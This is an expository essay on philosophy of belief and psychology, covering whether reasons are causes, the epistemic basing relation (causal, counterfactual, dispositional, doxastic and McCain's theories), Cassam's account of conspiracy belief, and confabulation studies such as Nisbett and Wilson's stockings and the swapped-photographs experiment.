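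She also describes a milder view, on which "Why did Erin leave?" really means "From her point of view, why leave?", so it is no surprise that the answer is sometimes false. But this view gets the juror wrong. From the juror's point of view, the fingerprints are an excellent reason to think the defendant guilty, but they are not why she thinks so. Dancy can avoid this mistake by denying that she formed her belief in the light of the fingerprints. However, he doesn't explain the difference between having a reason and believing something in the light of it, which is what Davidson wanted to know.

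Davidson's supporters also face problems. Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, objects that calling reasons causes doesn't tell us how we determine which reasons a person acted for. We can't observe whether the fingerprints caused the juror's belief. According to *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength*, Davidson's supporters also have to say that some reasons motivate people more strongly than others to explain why someone acts on one reason and not another. Their opponents can also make this claim.

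Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that Davidson's opponents have met his challenge, but offers a different argument that reasons are causes. People often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if their reasons cause their actions, and otherwise looks like an enormous coincidence. Belief is similar. When a station announces that the 8:15 train is not running, most passengers on the platform come to believe it, and it would be astonishing if the announcement had nothing to do with that. This is a good argument that people's reasons usually help to cause their beliefs, even if it doesn't show that "because" *means* "caused by".

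Hieronymi's own proposal is neutral about causes. She suggests that we explain an action by saying which considerations the person took to settle the question whether to do it, and she treats belief the same way. The fingerprints didn't settle for the juror whether the defendant was guilty, because she had already decided that he was. This seems right, and both sides can accept it, but they would still disagree about whether settling a question is a causal process.

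### Why does Oliver believe it?

Suppose Oliver's premise does help to cause his belief that explosives brought down the towers. Cassam thinks we still haven't explained the belief satisfactorily, because we have only traced it to another belief that is just as strange.

Cassam (2014), in *Cranks, Conspiracies, and the Hidden Self*, imagines learning more about Oliver. He also thinks that Prince Philip hired a hit squad to kill Princess Diana, and that Lee Harvey Oswald was not solely responsible for killing President Kennedy. Oliver's friends say that he is a careless thinker and rather gullible. His views about the towers now look like part of a pattern, and we can explain why he believes both his premise and his conclusion by saying that he is gullible.

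Explaining Oliver's belief by his gullibility is non-rationalizing, since being gullible is no reason to believe anything. But it differs from explaining the Paris belief by a head injury, because Oliver's gullibility works partly through his reasoning. According to Cassam, Oliver's reasons only strike him as reasons because he is gullible, cynical and prejudiced. One of his premises is that aircraft couldn't have brought down the towers, which he wouldn't believe if he were less cynical about the official studies.

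Observers can give this explanation, but Cassam thinks Oliver himself could not possibly accept it. He compares it to Moore's "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is." Oliver would be in a similar position if he said, "Explosives brought down the towers, but I believe that only because I'm gullible." The statement isn't contradictory, because gullible people are sometimes right, but it is hard to imagine him saying it sincerely. He could say it about a belief he had given up. He could also admit to being gullible in general, as long as he thought he had good evidence this time. But he can't easily accept the word "only", because it implies he has no other basis for the belief.

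The woman with the missing brother shows that Cassam's claim is a little too strong. She accepts that only her love for him makes her believe he is alive, and she can accept this because she already thinks she ought to stop believing it. If Oliver accepted that he believed in the explosives only because he was gullible, and went on believing in them, he would be in the same position and would be irrational in Scanlon's strict sense.

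### When the explanations compete

An explanation by character and an explanation by reasons can both be true. Suppose an accountant believes that a company is insolvent, and her premise is that its debts are greater than its assets. She discovered that premise because she is careful and reads the footnotes. Her carefulness explains how she came to accept the premise, and the premise explains why she believes the conclusion. The same can be true of Oliver, although his character leads him to a bad premise.

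The explanations compete if Oliver's character would have led him to the conclusion even without the premise. Suppose an engineer convinces him that aircraft could have brought down the towers, and within an hour he has found a new argument for explosives. When that one fails, he finds another. We would begin to suspect that he would have believed in the explosives whatever he had read, and that none of his arguments had much effect on his belief. His cynicism about officials might also explain why he blames *government agents*, which his premise can't explain.

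Learning about someone's character can undermine his reason in another way, even if the reason sustains his belief. Suppose Oliver believes in the explosives because of his premise, and accepts the premise because he believes anything he reads on his favorite website. If he realized this about himself, he would have evidence that one of his sources was bad, and he ought to become less confident of the premise. If the accountant realized how careful she was, she could reasonably become *more* confident. So whether explaining a belief by the believer's character makes it suspect depends on whether the trait makes a person more or less likely to get things right.

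Cassam says that a belief is unjustified if negligence or closed-mindedness produces or sustains it. This is more plausible when such traits sustain the belief now than when they only produced it. A gullible man might believe a stranger on a bus who tells him not to take two medicines together. If he then checks with a pharmacist and reads the leaflet carefully, his belief is justified, even though he would never have formed it if he had been less gullible.

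### Is gullibility a real explanation?

In a magazine article quoted in *Cassam on Conspiracy-Theory Thinking* (2015), Cassam writes that Oliver is gullible "because he believes things for which he has no good evidence". If gullibility meant only this, it wouldn't explain why he believes such things, just as saying that a pill has sleep-inducing powers doesn't explain why it makes people sleepy. Cassam needs gullibility to be a general tendency, one that would also make Oliver likely to believe a scam email offering him a share of a fortune.

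Cassam cites work by the psychologist Viren Swami and his colleagues as evidence of a general tendency. They found that the best predictor of whether someone believes one conspiracy theory is whether they believe others. They also asked people about a fictitious conspiracy behind Red Bull's success in Austria, and found that belief in the paranormal predicted belief in it. These findings show that such beliefs tend to go together, but that could also be because people pick them up from the same friends and websites. *Conspiracy theory as character flaw*, a post on the blog Mind Hacks, objects that there is much better evidence for the effects of social influence and common cognitive biases than for those of traits like gullibility.

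Some psychologists and philosophers, known as situationists, doubt that character explains much of what anyone does. Mark Alfano, for example, points to studies in which candy or a comedy film made people think more creatively. Cassam replies that Oliver's gullibility doesn't come and go with his mood. But when an audience member pointed out in 2014 that many conspiracy theorists are highly competent, Cassam agreed that it isn't enough to call them gullible or stupid. One of his own examples was Richard Popkin, a distinguished historian of philosophy who wrote a book arguing that an Oswald lookalike was involved in killing Kennedy.

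Cassam has since changed his mind. According to *Some Conspiracy Theories* (Dentith 2023), he wrote in 2019 that conspiracy theories are primarily political and that the character of the people who believe them is "a side issue". So gullibility may be the wrong explanation for most real conspiracy theorists' beliefs. But someone who believes a theory just because it suits his politics can't defend it by saying so, any more than Oliver can defend his by citing his gullibility. Levy thinks many such people treat what their own side says as evidence. If they do, their politics is part of a rationalizing explanation of their beliefs.

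### Judging the believer instead of the evidence

Philosophers who call themselves particularists, including Lee Basham and M R. X. Dentith, think we should judge each conspiracy theory on the evidence for and against it. In *The Problem of Conspiracism*, Dentith (2017) argues that we can't judge whether a theory is any good by showing that some people believe it for reasons unrelated to evidence. Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein also had a conspiracy theory, about Watergate, and they were right. Martha Mitchell, the wife of President Nixon's former attorney general, was also right when she told reporters that people around Nixon were breaking the law, although Nixon's aides spread the story that she was drinking and mentally unwell.

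Dentith complains that Cassam's only argument against Oliver's theory is that it is "baseless and false". That isn't quite fair, because Cassam also cites a study of how the towers collapsed. But Dentith is right that we have to look at the evidence first. We can't tell whether Oliver is gullible or well informed about the towers until we know whether his sources are good, so we can't use his gullibility to show that his theory is false.

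Another member of Cassam's audience asked whether it was worrying that Oliver could have given almost exactly the same lecture about Cassam, accusing him of believing everything the government says. Cassam answered that he didn't object to this kind of explanation, and that his objection to Oliver was "of course that he's wrong!" He admitted that anyone can find it unsettling to ask why they really believe what they do.

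His answer is reasonable, but being right doesn't by itself put someone in a better position than Oliver. A woman could be right about the towers because she believes whatever officials tell her, and she would be as gullible as he is. The better contrast is with people who have trusted the engineers and the websites as much as each deserves. Oliver would claim to have done this. To show that he hasn't, we would have to examine the steel, the debris and the qualifications of the people who run the websites, rather than his character.

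### Do we know why we believe things?

Cassam also uses Oliver to criticize two philosophers, Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle, whose view he calls "Harvard Rationalism". They think we can know our own beliefs by considering the reasons for them. If someone asks whether you think there will be a war, you think about troops and treaties rather than searching your mind for a belief about war, and you learn what you believe by making up your mind.

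Boyle extends this to *why* we believe things. In a passage that Cassam quotes, Boyle says that if I reason "P, so Q", I am normally in a position to know that I believe Q and to know "something about why", namely that I believe P and think that P shows that Q. Cassam replies that Oliver reasons this way and knows what he believes, but doesn't know that he believes it because he is gullible. To find that out, Oliver would need evidence about his own character, which he might not have, might misread, or might prefer not to look at. Cassam thinks that Moran and Boyle describe an ideally rational thinker rather than people as they are.

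Boyle could accept most of this. He says only that reasoning normally tells us *something* about why we believe a thing, and Oliver knows something about why he holds his belief if his premise helps to explain it. He can know what he concluded from websites without knowing how he came to trust them so much. Likewise, the accountant can know that she believes the company is insolvent because of its debts, even if it has never occurred to her that she is unusually careful.

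Davidson's argument raises a more serious problem for Boyle. Davidson agreed that people usually know their own reasons without needing evidence. But if a reason must be a cause, then to know your reason you have to know what caused your belief, and it is puzzling how you could know that just by thinking about the towers. Speaks finds little in Davidson that explains how you could. Psychologists have also found that people are sometimes wrong about what influenced them.

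Boyle's view is most convincing when someone has just worked something out. If you add up a restaurant bill and conclude that the waiter has overcharged you, there isn't much doubt about why you believe it. But Oliver has believed in the explosives for years. When he goes through his argument again, he can tell that he takes the premise to support the conclusion. He could tell that just as easily if a friend in a pub had first convinced him and he had found the argument only later.

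## What makes a cited reason the one a belief rests on?

Ruth and Colin are jurors in the same burglary trial. Both have heard that the defendant's fingerprints were inside the safe, both understand that this is strong evidence against him, and both believe he is guilty. Ruth believes it because of the fingerprints. Colin believes it because the defendant comes from the Hillside estate, and Colin assumes, though he would never admit it even to himself, that people from Hillside are thieves. If asked for their reasons, both will cite the fingerprints.

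Philosophers say that Ruth's belief is *based on* the fingerprints and that Colin's is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the *basing relation* holds between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief.

This is why having justification for a belief differs from holding it justifiably. A person *has justification* for a belief if her evidence supports it well enough, whether or not she uses that evidence. She *believes justifiably* if she also holds the belief in the right way, which nearly all philosophers think requires basing it on that evidence. Ruth and Colin both have justification for believing that the defendant is guilty, but only Ruth believes it justifiably.

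Patrick Bondy and Duncan Pritchard argue that this matters even if Colin's belief is true and his evidence is good, because someone like Colin is merely lucky to have good evidence. He would have believed the same thing if the police had found no fingerprints. Schönherr (2022) discusses their argument in *Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause*.

Even a belief based on good evidence can be badly held. Bondy and Carter, in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, cite John Turri's example of a juror who knows four facts that make a man's guilt overwhelmingly likely. She concludes from those facts that he is guilty, but her only reason for thinking they make it likely is a reading of tea leaves.

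### Reasons as causes

The simplest theory is that a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes the belief. Schönherr notes that Davidson's argument about reasons for action supports this view, since the basis of a belief must help explain why the person holds it.

A reason might cause a belief by producing it, or by sustaining it the way a rope holds up a hanging plant. Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia. Their belief may still rest on some forgotten book if a basis only needs to have produced the belief, but not if it has to sustain the belief now.

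Other cases suggest that what sustains a belief matters more than what produced it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone thinks every great poet is a revolutionary and that Pablo Neruda was one too, and concludes that Neruda was a great poet. He later realizes that this argument is invalid, but by then he has learned that Neruda won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and he thinks everyone who wins it is great. His belief no longer rests on the bad argument that produced it.

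Both versions of the causal theory have trouble with *deviant causal chains*, in which a reason causes a belief in the wrong way. Alvin Plantinga imagines suddenly seeing Sylvia and being so rattled that he drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but Sylvia's presence is not his reason for thinking so.

We could add that the reason must cause the belief in the normal way, but then we would have to say what the normal way is. Turri suggests that the reason must work through one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference. He compares this to a microwave, which exercises its power to heat things when it heats a cup of water as usual. If it malfunctions and starts a fire that boils the water, it causes the water to boil without exercising that power. Similarly, no habit of reasoning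 leads from a belief about Sylvia to the belief that one's leg is sore.

Ru Ye proposes instead that the reason must cause the belief *because* the person thinks the reason supports it. This also excludes the tea case, since Plantinga doesn't think that seeing Sylvia is evidence of a sore leg. However, Ram Neta describes a dying philosopher, Roderick, whose only achievement was to solve a famous problem about knowledge. A visitor proves to him that his solution fails. Roderick thinks this failure shows that his life was worthless. He falls into despair, which leads him to believe that his life was worthless. Neta holds that Roderick has not inferred this from the failure. But if Roderick despaired because he thought the failure showed his life was worthless, he seems to meet Ye's condition.

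### What would happen without the reason?

If the court learned that the police had mixed up the fingerprints with a set from another case, Ruth would change her mind about the defendant, but Colin wouldn't. This suggests a *counterfactual* theory, on which a belief is based on a reason if the person would not hold the belief without that reason.

This doesn't avoid the problem of the tea, since Plantinga wouldn't have believed that his leg hurt if he hadn't seen Sylvia. It also has a problem with backup causes. Suppose Ruth also heard from a reliable witness, and either the witness or the fingerprints would have convinced her. Without the fingerprints, she would still believe that the defendant was guilty, so on this theory her belief isn't based on them. By the same argument, it isn't based on the witness either, so the theory implies that her belief has no basis even though she has two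 good reasons for it.

A backup cause needn't even be active. In *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, Korcz (1997) borrows an example from Jonathan Kvanvig in which a timer turns on a lamp at seven o'clock. If the timer had failed, someone in the room would have turned on the lamp by hand. The timer turned the lamp on, even though the lamp would have been on without it.

A *dispositional* theory, which Schönherr attributes to Evans, is meant to avoid this problem. On this theory, a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise the belief when she loses the reason. Someone can have a disposition that never shows, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. If Ruth had ten reasons, each good enough to convince her, she would keep her belief after losing one, because the other nine would hide her disposition to revise it. Evans also requires her to *revise* the belief,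 which she does by thinking, so a belief that disappears when a surgeon removes a tumor wasn't based on the tumor.

It is hard to tell a hidden disposition from a missing one. If Ruth remains convinced after the court throws out the fingerprints, the witness may be the reason, or the fingerprints may never have mattered to her. To find out, we would have to see whether she stays convinced without the witness as well.

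Evans was willing to accept that when a person has such a disposition, the reason already helps to sustain the belief, which would make his theory a kind of causal theory. Schönherr disagrees, and imagines a juror, Judy, who decides that a defendant is guilty as soon as she sees his strange mustache. She then hears decisive evidence against him. She becomes disposed to give up her belief if the evidence collapses, and to keep it because of the evidence if the mustache stops convincing her. Until one of those things happens, Schönherr thinks, the evidence could be doing nothing to sustain her belief. He argues that her belief can still be justified. If so, defenders of the causal theory must either change it or deny that believing justifiably requires basing the belief on the reasons that justify it.

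Judy has to be disposed to give up her belief when the evidence is discredited, even though the mustache alone was enough to convince her before. It is hard to see why she would be, unless her belief had already come to rest partly on the evidence.

### McCain's interventions

In *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, McCain (2011) defends a causal theory meant to solve both problems. He starts from James Woodward's view that one thing causes another if changing the first, in an ideal experiment that interferes with nothing else, would change the second.

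In McCain's example, Agent Smith plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen. The device fails, but the wiring short-circuits and makes a spark, which starts a fire. The spark is an *actual cause* of the fire because there would have been no fire without it. The device is not an actual cause, because there would still have been a fire if it had worked and everything else had stayed the same. The short circuit is also an actual cause, but not a *direct* one, because it can start a fire only by making a spark. If we hold the spark fixed, changing the wiring makes no difference to whether there is a fire.

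On McCain's theory, a person's belief is based on her reasons if they meet three conditions:

1. Each reason is a direct cause of the belief.
2. Each reason is an actual cause of the belief.
3. The reasons would be enough to keep the belief in place if we switched off all its other direct causes.

This explains why Plantinga's belief about his leg isn't based on seeing Sylvia. If we hold the pain fixed, whether he saw her makes no difference to the belief. The theory can also deal with Ruth's two reasons. If we first take away the witness, her belief remains because of the fingerprints. If we then take away the fingerprints, the belief goes, so the fingerprints are one of its causes. Removing the two in the opposite order shows that the witness is also a cause.

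But requiring direct causes is awkward for longer chains of reasoning. Suppose Ruth infers from the fingerprints that the defendant opened the safe, and from this that he is guilty. On McCain's theory, her belief in his guilt is based on her belief that he opened the safe, but not on the fingerprints. McCain would say that it still *depends* on the fingerprints. Perhaps that is enough, but if someone asked Ruth for her reason, the fingerprints would be a good answer.

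### Does it matter what the believer thinks?

*Doxastic* theories (from the Greek word for belief) hold, in their simplest form, that a belief is based on a reason if the person thinks it is a good reason for the belief. Some philosophers, such as Robert Audi, make this only one of several conditions.

The usual objection is that such theories demand too much of children. In Paul Boghossian's example, Luke is playing hide-and-seek with Drew and sees Drew's bicycle against a tree. Luke thinks Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke has surely reasoned, but he may have no idea what a premise is. Bondy and Carter reply that young children ask and answer "why" questions, and so have some grasp of what it is to believe something for a good or bad reason.

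A worse problem is that people can be sincerely wrong about what their beliefs rest on. Colin thinks that the fingerprints are excellent evidence of guilt, so the simplest doxastic theory implies that his belief is based on them, just as Ruth's is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme example, in which Ezekiel believes whatever his cult leader tells him. The leader says that Ezekiel's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, and Ezekiel accepts this. But accepting it doesn't make his belief that he had eggs for breakfast rest on his belief in God.

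Neta's example of Toshiro, which Schönherr quotes, involves someone much more sensible. Toshiro watches a CNN report that Russian forces have bombed civilian targets in Syria. He trusts CNN, believes what it reported, and thinks the report justifies his belief. But subliminal messages from his television gave him the belief a few milliseconds before he understood the broadcast. They also left him temporarily unable to infer anything from the report combined with CNN's trustworthiness. Toshiro could sincerely cite the report as his reason, and it would be a good one, but it isn't why he holds the belief.

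Korcz describes the opposite mistake. Wiley has read about roadrunners, watched films of them and visited them at the zoo. While driving in the desert, he sees a blur cross the road. He knows that a small blur there is probably a roadrunner, and on that basis he believes that he saw one. But his head is so full of pictures of roadrunners that he thinks he saw the bird clearly. He gives this as his reason and would never mention the good basis his belief has.

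*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) also lists theories that appeal to what people would say in defense of their beliefs. Adam Leite defends a strong version, on which sincerely declaring something to be your reason makes it your reason. He points out that someone who says "this is my reason" is taking a position that others can criticize, not just guessing about her own psychology. It would be very odd for her to add that the reason is a lousy one.

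Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, have some sympathy with this view. They use it against Jonathan Schaffer, who imagines a demon that makes people believe things by guessing and later makes them think they followed the evidence. If sincerely citing good evidence made that evidence the basis, the demon's victims would have good bases for their beliefs.

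But Colin could then give his belief a good basis just by answering a question about it. When he cites the fingerprints, he does commit himself to defending them as evidence, but he would still believe that the defendant was guilty even if he had to admit that this defense had failed. Gilbert Harman seems closer to the truth in holding that when you wonder whether something is one of your reasons, you are wondering whether it influenced you.

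### Lehrer's lawyer

In 1971 Keith Lehrer described a lawyer who, Lehrer thought, could have knowledge because of evidence that has no influence on his belief. The lawyer is defending a client accused of eight murders. The evidence shows that the client committed the first seven, and everyone, including the lawyer, believes that he also committed the eighth. But the lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and he changes his mind when a reading indicates that his client is innocent of the eighth.

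He then goes through the evidence again and finds a complicated proof that the cards were right, and he understands that it shows his client is innocent. But the murders were so horrible that the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found. Without the cards, this desire would keep the proof from convincing him, and he would still think his client was guilty. So the proof didn't produce his belief and doesn't help to sustain it.

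Lehrer holds that the lawyer *knows* his client is innocent, because he has a proof and understands it. Assuming that knowledge requires a belief based on good reasons, the lawyer's belief must be based on the proof, since the cards aren't a good reason. So if Lehrer is right, any theory that requires a basis to be an actual cause is false.

Alvin Goldman found the example "unconvincing". When he clearly imagined that only the cards determined the lawyer's belief, it seemed wrong to him to say that the lawyer knew or justifiably believed that his client was innocent. Korcz reports three reasons Audi gave for the same verdict. The lawyer would have believed that his client was guilty if the cards had indicated it. He would have trusted the cards even if they were wrong about the client's innocence. And he would have believed other falsehoods about the crime if the cards had suggested them,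 such as that the client's spouse was the murderer. If Goldman and Audi are right, the case doesn't count against causal theories, because the lawyer has no knowledge for them to explain.

Korcz replies that we can change the story so that the cards are completely reliable and the lawyer knows this. The proof might then give him additional justification. But in this version the cards are a good reason too, so his knowing that his client is innocent no longer shows that his belief rests on the proof.

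Bondy and Carter take a position between these verdicts. They think that the lawyer bases his belief on the proof and that the belief is plausibly justified, but they allow that he may not know his client is innocent, because he could easily have drawn a different card. In a simpler case they offer, brain scientists have ensured that evidence about a client's guilt cannot affect his lawyer's belief that he is innocent. The lawyer examines the evidence skillfully and sees that it supports her belief. Bondy and Carter argue that she *infers* his innocence from the evidence, and that this is enough for her belief to be based on it.

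A causal theorist could say that she has only checked her belief against the evidence. If she had found that the evidence pointed to guilt, she would still have believed her client was innocent. So it is hard to accept that her belief rests on the evidence, however well she understands it.

People may also disagree about Lehrer's lawyer because they imagine him differently. In Kvanvig's summary, without the cards the lawyer would be unable to *see* that the evidence proves his client's innocence. The cards might then have helped him see this, so that the proof could start to support his belief. A causal theorist can agree that this lawyer knows. The case refutes causal theories only if the lawyer could see that the proof was conclusive and still not be persuaded by it. The woman who accepts the coastguard's report but believes that her brother is alive shows that people can be like this.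 But if the lawyer is like her, and only the cards make him believe in his client's innocence, Goldman's verdict seems right.

Marshall Swain tried to accept Lehrer's verdict while keeping a connection with causes. On his theory, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it or *would have* caused it if the actual cause had been absent. We imagine the lawyer without the cards, but still with the proof and his belief in his client's innocence. His desire for a single killer can't be overpowering him in this situation, or he wouldn't have the belief. So the proof would have caused it.

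Turri objects that this confuses making a difference with being able to make one. In his example, Curt Schilling wins a baseball game for the Red Sox while Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse. Martinez would have pitched and won if Schilling hadn't pitched, but he contributed nothing to the actual victory.

Joseph Tolliver's objection to Swain's theory is about a physics student who measures the length of a pendulum and uses it to calculate how long each swing takes. She could also have calculated the length from the time. Tolliver thinks that if she had held both beliefs without measuring anything, her belief about the time would have caused her belief about the length. The theory therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the time, even though she calculated the time from the length.

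### Removing the reason, the prejudice, or both

Suppose we could take away Colin's evidence about the fingerprints, his prejudice against people from Hillside, or both, and see whether he still thought the defendant was guilty. The results would depend on whether the fingerprint evidence helps sustain his belief. In one version, it doesn't, and without his prejudice Colin would consider it good evidence but remain undecided. In the other version, the evidence and the prejudice both sustain his belief, and either would be enough on its own.

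| | The fingerprints do nothing | Both sustain the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the fingerprints | He still believes it | He still believes it |
| Remove the prejudice | He stops believing it | He still believes it |
| Remove both | He stops believing it | He stops believing it |
| Basis on the causal theory | Prejudice | Both |
| Basis on the counterfactual theory | Prejudice | Neither |
| Basis on the doxastic theory | Fingerprints | Fingerprints |
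| Basis on the dispositional theory | Prejudice | Both |
| Basis on McCain's theory | Prejudice | Both |

Removing the fingerprints alone has the same result in both versions, so Colin's belief may have been based on them even if he is still convinced after the court throws them out. To find out whether it was, we have to remove the prejudice too.

Even all three removals may not settle what Colin's belief rests on. Suppose the fingerprints play no part in sustaining his belief while he has his prejudice, but would convince him if he lost it. The removals would then have the same results as when both sustain his belief. On the causal theory, however, his belief now rests only on the prejudice, while Swain would count the fingerprints as well. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what sustains the belief now, as well as what would make Colin give it up.

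On the doxastic theory, Colin's belief rests on the fingerprints in every version, because he always thinks they are good evidence and never thinks this about the defendant's address. The theory correctly identifies the reason he is prepared to defend. But it doesn't distinguish him from Ruth, and the basing relation was supposed to explain the difference between them.

### What a sincere report can show

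When people give a reason for a belief, we tend to ask whether they are sincere and whether the reason supports the belief. Colin is sincere in citing the fingerprints, and they do support his conclusion. But unless Leite is right that a sincere declaration settles what a belief rests on, this doesn't show that his belief rests on the fingerprints.

It helps to ask Colin what he would think if the fingerprints turned out to belong to a police officer. But his answer would only be a prediction about himself, and he might sincerely but wrongly predict that he would change his mind. We would have better evidence if the court threw out the fingerprints and we saw whether he changed it. The full test would also require removing his prejudice, which nobody can do. Researchers can come closer with language models by changing a model's input and running it again.

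If the fingerprints are genuine, Colin has still given the other jurors a good reason to convict, whatever his own belief rests on.

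## How accurately do people report why they believe something?

Colin, an imaginary person, sincerely cites the fingerprints as his reason for believing that the defendant is guilty, but his belief rests on a prejudice. Psychologists have spent about fifty years trying to find out how often real people make this mistake. They usually change one detail of a situation for some people but not for others. If the two groups respond differently, the detail probably affected their responses, and the psychologists can see whether people mention it when they explain why they responded as they did.

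Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. A man asked how he came up with his mother's maiden name will probably say that it just came to him, but he will have plenty to say about why he took his job. Nisbett and Wilson thought he can't observe the cause in either case. He explains why he took the job by working out what would plausibly lead someone to take a job like that, so his explanation is right only if his theory about people happens to fit him.

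### The stockings

In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson pretended to be running a consumer survey and asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson also found a position effect when they showed 378 people four different nightgowns. They discovered both effects by accident, after trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

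It isn't surprising that nobody volunteered position as a reason. "Why do you think this pair is the best?" sounds like a request to defend a judgment, and being on the right isn't evidence that a pair of stockings is good. But the direct question about position was clearly about causes. If position influenced many of the people who said it hadn't, they were unaware of a cause of their own judgments.

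They may still have been right about what those judgments rested on. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and switches to each new pair that seems at least as good as her current choice. If all four pairs are identical, she will end up with the last one. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers might have a habit of holding off on choosing the garments they see first. If the last pair also looks a little finer to her when she reaches it, and she says that is why she chose it, she has correctly reported her reason. The position of the stockings explains why they look finer to her, just as Oliver's gullibility explains why the websites convinced him.

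*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related criticism, that skeptics who cite the stockings study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to tell us about. In a 2014 review, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned more generally how much of our decision making is unconscious.

However, we don't know that the last pair looked finer to anyone. Another shopper might have picked it with nothing particular in mind and then searched for something to say. If she sincerely said she chose it for its fine knit, she would be *confabulating*, which means sincerely giving a false account of why one believes or chose something. We can't distinguish between these two shoppers from the experiment. We also can't tell which shoppers were influenced by position, since about a quarter would have chosen the right-most pair if position had made no difference.

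Popular books often treat ignorance of such influences as irrational. Dan Ariely writes that "we are pawns in a game whose forces we largely fail to comprehend." *Predictably Irrational?* argues that merely being ignorant of yourself isn't irrational on any recognizable conception of irrationality. A shopper who doesn't know that the stockings' position influenced her has no judgment that conflicts with her belief about them. She would be irrational in Scanlon's strict sense if the interviewer convinced her that the four pairs were identical and she agreed that she should stop believing the last pair was better, but still believed it.

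### Where do wrong explanations come from?

In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things like a detergent. Memorizing the relevant pair raised the average frequency of the expected answer, such as "Tide" for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for an answer. Instead they said things like "My mother uses Tide" or "I like the Tide box".

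These answers may have been more accurate than they look. Since 10% of people gave the expected word without any help, about half of the students who gave it after memorizing the pair would probably have given it anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" could have been the right explanation. Even for the others, the word pair might have influenced their answer only because their mothers used Tide. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that participants may often have been right that something else influenced them more.

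A study about a teacher is harder to explain in this way. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful of his students. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those who saw the cold version denied that disliking the teacher had affected their view of his accent. They said that disliking his accent had made them dislike him, but the effect seems to have run in the opposite direction.

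People also reported influences that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson asked 152 students to read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to how moving people found the extract, but 86% of those who read the passage said it had increased the emotional impact. Students whose version didn't include the passage predicted almost exactly the same effect.

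That last result supports Nisbett and Wilson's theory about where explanations come from. If the readers had observed the passage's effect on themselves, they should have known more about it than people who were only guessing. But both groups gave the same wrong answer, presumably because they shared the idea that a detail like a filthy crib makes a sad story sadder.

These studies don't measure how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also admitted that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

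### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect false explanations from individual people. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

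The researchers excluded two people who had seen how the trick worked, leaving 354 swaps. People noticed only 46 of them (13%) at the time. Afterwards the researchers told the participants about the swaps and let anyone who claimed to have noticed something pick out the photographs they suspected. Even counting these later detections, people noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. They did somewhat better when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Of those who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick on them.

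Some people then explained their choice by a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had chosen a blond woman might say that he chose her because she had dark hair. That can't have been his reason, because the woman he chose was blond. This is a clear case of confabulation, and identifying it doesn't require comparing groups. He is wrong about his reason itself, whereas the stocking study left open whether people were wrong about their reasons or only about a more distant cause.

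Other people evidently remembered something about the face they had originally chosen, because their explanations fitted that face instead, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding. Many explanations were too general to classify, since they could have applied to either face.

Johansson and colleagues also compared the explanations for swapped and genuine choices. Independent raters, who didn't know which were which, found both kinds equally detailed, emotional and confident. People questioned their own motives slightly more often after a swap, but did so in only 5% of those explanations. The researchers mention a "radical reading", according to which we should also be suspicious of the explanations people gave for their genuine choices.

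This reading goes too far if it means that those explanations were probably false. A stranger who gives you wrong directions to the station can sound exactly like one who gives you the right ones, and most strangers may still know the way. But because mistaken explanations can sound like correct ones, a detailed and confident explanation isn't much evidence that someone is right about her reasons.

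The participants also had no reason to suspect a trick, so they naturally assumed that the photograph they were handed was the one they had picked. They had just chosen between two strangers, sometimes in two seconds, and may have remembered little of what attracted them. So they looked at the face in front of them, found something they liked, and assumed that this was what they had liked before. That inference was sensible, but it rested on the false premise that they had chosen this face. The man who cites the dark hair believes that he chose a dark-haired woman, and he may well think that dark hair is attractive. His attitudes fit together, so he is not irrational in the strict sense.

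### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People can also keep a belief after its original basis is gone. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. They asked the students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity, and then told them they had done well or badly. The researchers had assigned these results at random beforehand. They later explained this thoroughly, but the students' views of their own abilities still reflected the false results.

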